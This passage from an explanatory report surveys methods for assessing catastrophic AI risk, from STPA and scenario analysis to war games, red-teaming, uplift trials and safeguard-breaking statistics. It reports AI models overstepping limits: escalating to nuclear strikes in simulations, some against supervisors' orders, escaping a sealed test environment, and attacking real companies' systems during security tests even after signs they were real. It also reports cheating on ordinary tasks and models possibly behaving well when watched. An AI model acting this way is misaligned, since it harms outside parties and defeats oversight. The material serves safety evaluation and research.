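Mylius tested STPA on an existing sketch of a safety case for an AI system that a company uses internally. The analysis produced a list of possible technical, human and organisational contributing factors, which the company could check against its safety case. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding additions to it is only modest evidence for STPA. Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same factors, so the case against relying on unstructured discussion is stronger than the case for STPA in particular. Mylius suggests that companies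 start with a pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat model and record the cost.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) combined STPA with two companion methods. They studied a generic AI developer that uses an AI coding agent internally, and reconstructed its organisation from public documents, including laws and real companies' safety frameworks.

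One companion method, *Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis*, suits systems that analysts know only from a description. They use the description to identify who is responsible for each task, what authority that person has and what information they receive. If the description omits any of this, they record a gap instead of guessing. They then check each thing the plan requires against other evidence and mark it as met, violated or unknown.

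Carlucci and colleagues found four duties with no named owner in the public documents: maintaining access policies, assessing and summarising catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting a system, and reporting incidents. They stress that companies may have assigned these duties internally without saying so. Still, outsiders can't verify from these documents who is responsible, which matters for the risk assessments and summaries because California's SB 53 requires them.

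Analysts use the other companion method, the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, to study how ordinary work drifts. They describe each activity by its input, output, required conditions, resources, controls and timing, and look at how small variations in one activity affect the next. In a reactor, for example, a maintenance crew might test a valve a few days late, a storeroom might run short of spare parts and a manager might postpone a repair to avoid a shutdown. Each of these could be within the plant's rules, but together they might leave the valve unreliable for months.

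When Carlucci and colleagues applied this method to the AI developer, they identified four patterns in which normal variation could gradually reduce the margin of safety. They present these as possibilities to investigate because they had no data on whether any of them occurs. The method is meant for observing people at work, but they had only documents. It also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it can't cover an AI system that does.

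In the 2019 essay on nuclear war, Leveson argued for keeping AI out of nuclear command systems altogether, because engineers could not provide adequate assurance of its behaviour even with the new methods of analysis.

### Objections and replies

Two teams using STPA on the same system may draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept this and regard their own results as one defensible application of the methods. They say the methods let others inspect analysts' judgements but can't eliminate those judgements. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the best available guide when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. Shared standards could reduce the variation, and the engineering body SAE International published one for STPA in March 2025.

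The variation also means that a finished analysis can still miss unsafe actions. Pereira and colleagues consider it an advantage that the work is finished once analysts have examined every control action. With 30 control actions and four ways for each to be unsafe, analysts fill in 120 entries, and an inspector can check them all. But if the analysts left a controller out of the diagram, they will have no entries for its actions. Hazard and operability studies have a similar limit.

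STPA also doesn't produce probabilities. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates can't support decisions about trade-offs. Leveson replies that the usual calculations assume failures happen at random, which is untrue of software and people. A design flaw in software causes the same error whenever the same conditions arise. *Engineering a Safer World* adds that early in a design nobody can know how likely a hazard is, so engineers would be wrong to dismiss any hazard as improbable. They can rank hazards by severity or by how easy they are to prevent. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their results because numbers derived from public documents would look more precise than they were.

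These replies justify leaving out probabilities while engineers can still change the design, but they are less helpful to someone deciding whether a finished system is safe enough. In Pereira and colleagues' fictional example, the specification requires accidental launch to be "improbable". Analysts could use STPA to find and block many routes to an accidental launch, but they would need other evidence to show that the system meets that requirement.

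Another objection is about where the analysis stops. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their system around the AI developer, and treated deaths or the loss of human control over critical infrastructure as losses to society, outside that system. Leveson answers that analysts choose the boundary and can redraw it to include regulators, lawmakers or international bodies.

*Engineering a Safer World* describes how a researcher named Couturier applied this wider kind of analysis to Vioxx, a painkiller that stayed on the US market until 2004 although trials had linked it to heart attacks. The control structure included the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), drug companies, doctors and patients. Couturier found no obvious gaps in who was responsible for safety, but companies had strong financial reasons to keep selling the drug and resist warnings about it. Assigning someone a safety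 duty therefore does not guarantee that they will carry it out well. Couturier concluded that most of the reforms Congress passed in 2007 would help, but that they concentrated on the FDA and left pressures elsewhere that could undermine the reforms.

Redrawing the boundary is most useful when somebody has authority over everyone inside it, as Congress did over the drug industry. A diagram of Europe in 1914 would show several governments, each directing its own army and railways, with no higher authority to enforce constraints on them all. Analysts could list each government's unsafe control actions, such as mobilising too early, but to judge whether a government would take them, they would also need to know how it expected its rivals to respond.

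## How are scenarios and war games used to find routes to large-scale war?

Routes to war depend on the choices of rival governments, each trying to guess what the others will do, and often involve no malfunction or misuse. Fault trees and STPA do not handle such routes well, so researchers write scenarios in which one government's decision leads to another's, or ask people to play the governments in a war game.

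### How a new technology could make war more likely

Several published accounts describe how a clash could grow before leaders understand it if weapons and advisory software act within seconds. Johnson (2020), in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, argues more broadly that AI advice would destabilise relations between nuclear powers because it would replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. CSIS, a Washington think tank, disputes this in *Algorithmic Stability*. It expects no senior leader to hand every decision to an algorithm, and expects that a system trained on past crises would usually treat war as unlikely because wars are rare.

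AI could also undermine nuclear deterrence, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND, a US research organisation, thought better analysis of intelligence and sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable, and so push them into drastic steps. In its paper, RAND adds that rivals may react to an ability they wrongly believe exists. CSIS objects that such accounts often ignore how better information can calm a crisis.

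A warning system or adviser could also misread the evidence. During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger than the one on the screens, and did not recommend retaliation. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* calls it "anyone's guess" whether an AI system would have reached the same conclusion.

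In other accounts, the race to build AI is dangerous whatever the finished systems do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a pathway in which competition between countries raises tension until a minor event starts a war.

CSIS objects that most claims of this kind rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and games not designed as tests. This is a fair reason to design better tests, but it isn't evidence that the pathways are unrealistic.

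### From driving forces to scenarios

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, made scenarios a standard tool of military planning. He wrote out imaginary sequences of events leading to nuclear war, looking for the points where leaders could choose differently. Businesses later took up the method, most famously the oil company Shell.

In the usual procedure described by Koessler and Schuett, an organisation picks a few *driving forces* (important events or trends) and combines them in every consistent way. It writes a story about how each combination could come about, then discusses which risks that scenario would create or worsen. The simplest version is a two-by-two matrix, which gives four scenarios. An energy company, for example, might consider whether the government directs the industry or leaves it alone, and whether natural gas development goes well or badly. For AI, Koessler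 and Schuett suggest forces such as US-China relations and trends in military use.

*Morphological analysis*, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, handles more forces. If the energy company adds demand, which might grow slowly, steadily or fast, there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. If its analysts decide that fast growth can't coincide with poor gas development, they can cross out two combinations, leaving ten.

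Checking pairs this way saves a lot of work on larger problems. Ten forces with three possible values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, too many to read. But there are only 45 pairs of forces, each with nine pairs of values, so the analysts make 405 judgements. A computer then discards every combination that contains an impossible pair.

In *cross-impact analysis*, experts estimate how likely each event is, then how much it would change the likelihood of every other event if it occurred. For ten events, they make ten initial estimates and 10 × 9 = 90 adjustments. A computer can use these to simulate many futures and count how often events occur together. Koessler and Schuett cite Kilian and colleagues, who used the method in 2023 to generate scenarios of how AI and society might develop.

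None of these techniques provides a way to choose which forces to use. Koessler and Schuett also warn that there is little evidence that the resulting scenarios come true, so nobody should treat them as forecasts. But if events keep following one of the dangerous scenarios, that is a warning sign and a reason to act.

Detailed stories can also seem more likely than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. This error is the reverse of the "multiple-stage fallacy",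 which makes an outcome look too unlikely. Analysts need detail to see where someone could intervene, but each added detail makes the exact story less likely.

### A scenario exercise for AI

Chin's exercise covers six catastrophic risks. The first three are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and a sudden loss of control over an AI system. Chin chose these because AI companies usually test for the relevant abilities. The other three are a gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Chin added them because they differ in kind from the first three and because people increasingly regard them as credible.

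Chin classifies each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the chain of causes is linear, and whether the harm is a direct effect. Chin then identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, and adds a flowchart of one example scenario and a historical parallel. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure.

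War fits this scheme less well. Chin classes it as unintentional, non-linear and "second-order", meaning that it follows from other effects of AI. The hazard is a destabilised geopolitical environment, which is itself the result of earlier steps. Chin says that almost anything could be the event, which may well be true but doesn't help a government decide what to watch for. The exercise is more helpful for deciding where to intervene. Chin expects diplomacy to do more than changes to AI development to prevent war, because the danger lies in relations between countries.

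The historical parallel is the Cold War, when superpower rivalry made wars in places such as Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense. This is good evidence that a race can worsen other conflicts, but weaker evidence that it leads to war between the main rivals, because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly.

Chin acknowledges leaving out other plausible routes to each harm and not estimating probability or severity. Chin also treats the six risks separately, while noting that they could combine. The scenario for a sudden loss of control comes from a published work of fiction, because people who write about that risk seldom spell out the physical steps.

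### War games with human players

In a Hoover Institution interview, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider defines a war game as having human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. The designers write the opening crisis and assign roles. Players choose their moves, and a control team works out the results and prepares the next round. Afterwards everyone discusses what happened. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, consider this discussion essential because the players' reasons can be more informative than their moves, especially if the game is played only once or twice.

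A game can change how officials think. In 1983 the US war game Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that left the world in ruins. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the outcome shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Players can also use a game to test a precaution. The Hoover Institution and the Center for a New American Security ran a game about uncrewed aircraft and ships. According to Breaking Defense, the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for such craft even if China refused to.

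Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, used a RAND war game to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect a conventional conflict. Players signaled resolve by changing how much freedom their machines had to act. The speed of the machines then led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. They called the work exploratory. One game can show that a pathway is possible, but not how often a real crisis would follow it.

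In early 2023, CSIS ran a war game as a randomised experiment. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience, played Green, a nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a rival nuclear power, Purple. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and told only one of them how extensively Purple used AI. Both groups otherwise received the same information. The players didn't know that CSIS had scripted Purple's moves to escalate in every round, from a crisis to limited strikes and then to widespread conventional attacks.

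The groups did not differ significantly in how much pressure they applied during the opening crisis or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. In the last round, players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons. Some of the second group argued that a stronger response would make up for what they didn't know.

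The results don't show whether AI is inherently escalatory, though CSIS took them as evidence that it isn't. Both groups faced a rival that used AI, so the comparison shows only the effect of knowing more about the rival's AI. CSIS suggests adding a group whose rival has no AI. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate difference in nuclear risk.

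People in a game also know that nobody will die. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, say that games give players a strong bias towards action that real leaders don't share. Nobody can measure the size of this bias for nuclear war, because no war between nuclear-armed states has escalated that far. Randomising players into groups partly avoids the problem, because if players in both groups are a little too aggressive, the difference between the groups may still be informative even when the overall level of violence isn't.

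### Language models as players

Researchers can run a game hundreds of times if language models play the governments. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five off-the-shelf models. Each controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first, and although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. The same paper describes a 2025 study with similar results for 12 later models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

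Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Payne adapted Kahn's 44-step "escalation ladder" into 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more extreme one, to represent an accident.

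| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are for use on the battlefield, and strategic ones are for attacking an enemy's homeland. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a less extreme action it had chosen. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

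GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

Researchers disagree about why the models escalated. Payne suggests that training may have left them able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Panda and Reddie point to the text the models were trained on, because published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter others.

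League and Dawson suspect that a war game's rules affect whether it turns nuclear. In their own simulation, models playing two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute set their own goals and avoided war. They avoided it again after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. But when that side was given the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their models wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu as Payne's did. They say they can't tell which difference mattered, and propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to find out.

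Running a simulation more times won't correct a bias that appears in every run. In League and Dawson's simulations of the Napoleonic Wars, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened in the game. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation.

Small changes to the question can also change a model's answer. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North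 Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

Actual nuclear use was rare in the benchmark. The model that recommended it most often did so in 1.9% of its answers, while Payne observed nuclear use in 64–86% of games. Part of the gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about 26% of games. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the models, the scenarios or the pressure of a continuing contest.

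### Comparing models with people

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. A few studies have compared people and models directly. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, in which a new AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams responding to the same crisis.

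Of 21 possible actions, the teams simulated by GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The simulated teams were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but those simulated by GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon to select targets. The simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. That is a serious weakness in a tool for studying war, where much may depend on who is in charge.

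Models may also agree less with people as a crisis continues. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of students in four simulations, three of them about international tensions. Depending on the model, its choices matched the students' 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other.

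In a third kind of test, people play against a model. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which 15 NATO military representatives faced an older version of ChatGPT, playing Russia, in a dispute over a drilling platform near Svalbard. The model combined armed coast guard ships, a ban on oil exports, an invented legal justification and staged media footage, and the players disagreed about how to respond. Outside experts on Russia found it too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat, partly because its instructions penalised escalation.

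In war games, League and Dawson's model started a nuclear war after they gave it a goal, while Wolfe's model avoided one after its instructions penalized escalation. Such games are therefore a poor guide to how likely a war is, but they could help anyone planning to use a model as a military adviser find out which instructions make its advice dangerous.

### Reviews of new weapons

Governments have sometimes had to consider the wider effects of a weapon before putting it into service. In 1975 the US Congress began to require *arms control impact statements* with requests to fund nuclear weapons and other major military programmes. Officials had to explain how each programme might affect arms control policy and negotiations.

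In at least one case, US officials identified a route to war before a weapon was deployed. The MX was a planned missile accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. In their statement for the 1980 budget, officials warned that in an extreme crisis, Soviet leaders who feared losing their missiles might feel pressure to strike first. The United States deployed the MX anyway, in 1986. Congress limited the deployment to 50 missiles in silos, but mainly because of a dispute over how to protect the missiles from attack.

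The statements gave Congress information and arguments, but they could not stop a programme. The administration seeking funding for a programme also wrote its statement, and the law did not allow courts to review whether the statement was adequate. The United States no longer produces these statements.

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, countries that have joined the protocol must review any new weapon they study, develop or acquire to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

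A review can lead a government to reject a weapon, change its design or restrict its use. It is hard to know how often this happens, because the protocol doesn't require governments to publish their reviews and doesn't appoint an outside body to check them. Reviewers consider whether using the weapon would be lawful, not how a rival might react to it. A system for tracking missile submarines injures nobody, so it could pass easily even if it made a rival fear losing its ability to retaliate.

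## What can red-teaming and other tests before release establish?

Much of the evidence about AI hazards comes from tests, because developers have to run a model to find out what it can do. Officials reviewing a new missile, by contrast, know what its designers built it to do.

### Playing the adversary

In *red-teaming*, people or programs play the adversary. The name comes from US military exercises during the Cold War, in which a red team played the Soviet side against a blue team. By the 1970s the US Air Force was asking specialists to try to break into its computers, and companies later paid for the same service.

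In an early project, Anthropic worked with experts to look for ways AI models could threaten national security. It concluded that models might soon pose such a threat if nobody took precautions, and that precautions could reduce the danger substantially. It also wanted a procedure it could repeat across many subjects.

A *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, is easy to repeat. The testing company Gray Swan has run 54 models through the same benchmarks for its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, so anyone can compare them. But a benchmark measures only the hazards for which somebody has already written tasks. People doing open-ended red-teaming can follow up anything odd and may find a hazard nobody has listed. If they find nothing, the result is hard to interpret, because another team might have looked somewhere else.

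Testers can use open-ended testing to improve their benchmarks. Gray Swan runs public contests, with more than $1 million in prizes so far, and draws on participants' attacks when it tests models. It keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. A model trained on them might learn to refuse those requests but still answer similar ones.

### From threat model to decision

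In autumn 2026, for example, SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, helped test OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes four kinds of test, chosen to address the threat that somebody might use the model to misuse biology: questions requiring specialist knowledge, longer tasks that the model had to carry out on a computer, a mixture of hazardous and harmless requests to see which the model refused, and open-ended questioning by virologists.

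Testers then have to bring out the model's full ability, a step researchers call *elicitation*. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it. SecureBio therefore tested a version of the model with no biological safeguards. It took OpenAI's suggestions on how to get the best performance but kept control of its methods. On a test of practical virology, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. It did slightly better than its predecessor on some tests and worse on others.

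Testing the safeguards is a separate task. OpenAI protects GPT-6.2 Astra against biological misuse in two ways. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called *classifiers* block dangerous conversations. SecureBio switched off the classifiers to test whether the model would refuse on its own. On one set of hazardous requests, an early version refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier models had refused them all. With every safeguard on, the refusal rate was 100% throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

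The last step is to judge whether the results are good enough, which depends on where the developer sets its threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 Anthropic changed one of its thresholds from AI that could "significantly help" people seeking novel weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model with the same test scores could cross the old threshold but not the new one. A test score also isn't a probability of harm, and Turner (2026) examines how much the two differ in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*.

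### Uplift studies

A model can score well on a benchmark but be little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't carry out its advice. Researchers use an *uplift study* to measure how much a model helps people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access.

In a typical study, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups so that the groups are similar on average. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the other can use only the internet, since anyone planning harm can already search it. Both groups attempt the same tasks, which stand in for dangerous work. The researchers should choose their main measure of success in advance, so that they can't pick a convenient one after seeing the results, and the graders should not know who had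 AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices with biology tasks in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The main measure was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

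So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did better on most other measures. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages of the work, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. In an analysis they devised after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

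Participants who had AI came to think it had helped them less than they first believed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

On computer-based tasks, the effect was much larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

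In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' conversations with the models and found that frequent wrong advice was one reason for the disappointing laboratory results. The results therefore don't necessarily show that AI can supply knowledge but not practical skill. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those in the trial. This makes the trial less reassuring about later models, because better advice would remove one of the obstacles.

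Earlier studies were smaller or less conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts, neither of which found a significant effect. In a later Anthropic trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. According to Zhang and colleagues, results like these contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safety measures to Opus 4.

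Timing limits how useful such studies can be before a release. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published it about six months after it ended. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

### How well safeguards hold

Gray Swan publishes results for new models soon after their release. Here are its figures for three models released in November 2026:

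| Model | Chemical safeguards broken, per attempt | Biological safeguards broken, per attempt | Runs in which the model cheated on an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The safeguard figures measure how often one attempt from Gray Swan's collection of attacks succeeds. They are useful for comparing models that faced the same attacks, but they understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, 24 attempts would give a roughly even chance of at least one break:

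1 − (1 − 0.029)²⁴ ≈ 51%

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from failures, as Touzet and colleagues pointed out about fraudulent emails. But a developer may notice repeated attempts and suspend the account. The rate also doesn't show whether the answer was correct or whether the recipient could have used it.

Attackers differ in skill too. Gray Swan held a public contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 157,308 of those attempts (2.8%) succeeded. About three-quarters of the participants never broke a model. The other 1,179 averaged about 133 successes each, so the overall rate describes neither a typical participant nor a skilled one. The published success rates also varied by model, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

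Another approach is to estimate what a reliable break would cost an attacker. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four models this way in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Analysts can relate a cost to a threat model more easily than a percentage, because they can compare it with what a particular kind of attacker could afford. The estimate still applies only to the attacks the testers tried.

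Safeguards can also change after a test. SecureBio now repeats its refusal tests regularly because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology questions to 57% in early November. Most other scores hardly moved, but developers and users can't assume that a result from launch day still holds.

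### Why a clean result proves little

One bad outcome in a test shows that a model can fail. No number of good outcomes shows that it can't. Suppose that a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 such trials, the limit is 0.03%, so the model could still fail on about 300 of a million similar tasks.

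Catastrophic failures need a far tighter limit. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% threshold for the chance of catastrophe over the whole period of use. If the model performs a million tasks in that period, and a failure on any of them would be catastrophic, the failure rate has to be below about one in a billion per task. Testers would need 3 billion trials without a failure to establish that. Kent found the same weakness in the argument from the Moon's survival.

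Even the 3/*n* limit assumes that the trials are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive, but attackers don't choose inputs at random. A red team can partly compensate by searching for the worst inputs. But the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may find inputs the red team never considered, and attackers may search with more resources. A model might also behave well on purpose when it suspects that it is in training.

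The Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate the probability of rare failures from a model's internal workings instead of waiting to observe one. Suppose that a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and that each is active one time in 100. If they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. As with the reactor's two pumps, the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. So far the method has not outperformed *importance sampling*, in which testers try more of the inputs likely to cause a failure and then adjust the estimate to account for this.

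A different weakness of ability tests is that they stop measuring improvement once models can do nearly everything in them. Anthropic reached this point with Model 2, its unreleased internal model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A developer can't use such high scores to argue that a model is unable to do harm, and must rely on the model's safeguards and behaviour instead.

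The Next Web reports that Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests, although employees were already using it heavily for programming and other work.

### Tests that reached real computers

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. A misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told to find secret information on a fictional target and that they had no internet access. They were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal when testers want to measure a model's full ability.

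Anthropic later published a longer assessment covering four incidents. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a real security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but, because the company shared a name with the fictional target, assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the systems were real. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

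Other testers reported similar incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it had deliberately been given internet access. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had used an unknown flaw to escape from a sealed test environment.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the conditions for resuming them. Testers should normally isolate the model from the internet and check the isolation before every test. They should state the limits of the exercise as instructions, monitor it continuously and make sure the task has a solution, because models often look for other routes when a task is impossible. These precautions make testing safer, but a sealed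 environment is less realistic, so a model may recognise it more easily.

The incidents showed how difficult it is to tell how a model interprets its surroundings. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this description and called the incidents closer to operational failures, but it changed its view after further experiments. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the preceding conversation, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

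Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might behave better if they thought the consequences were real, so the simulation may overstate the danger. A test would understate the danger if a model recognised it and behaved well because it was being watched.

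Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a security exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution, but it has now added one to its tests. Testing did reveal an unlisted hazard, but only because the precautions around the test failed.

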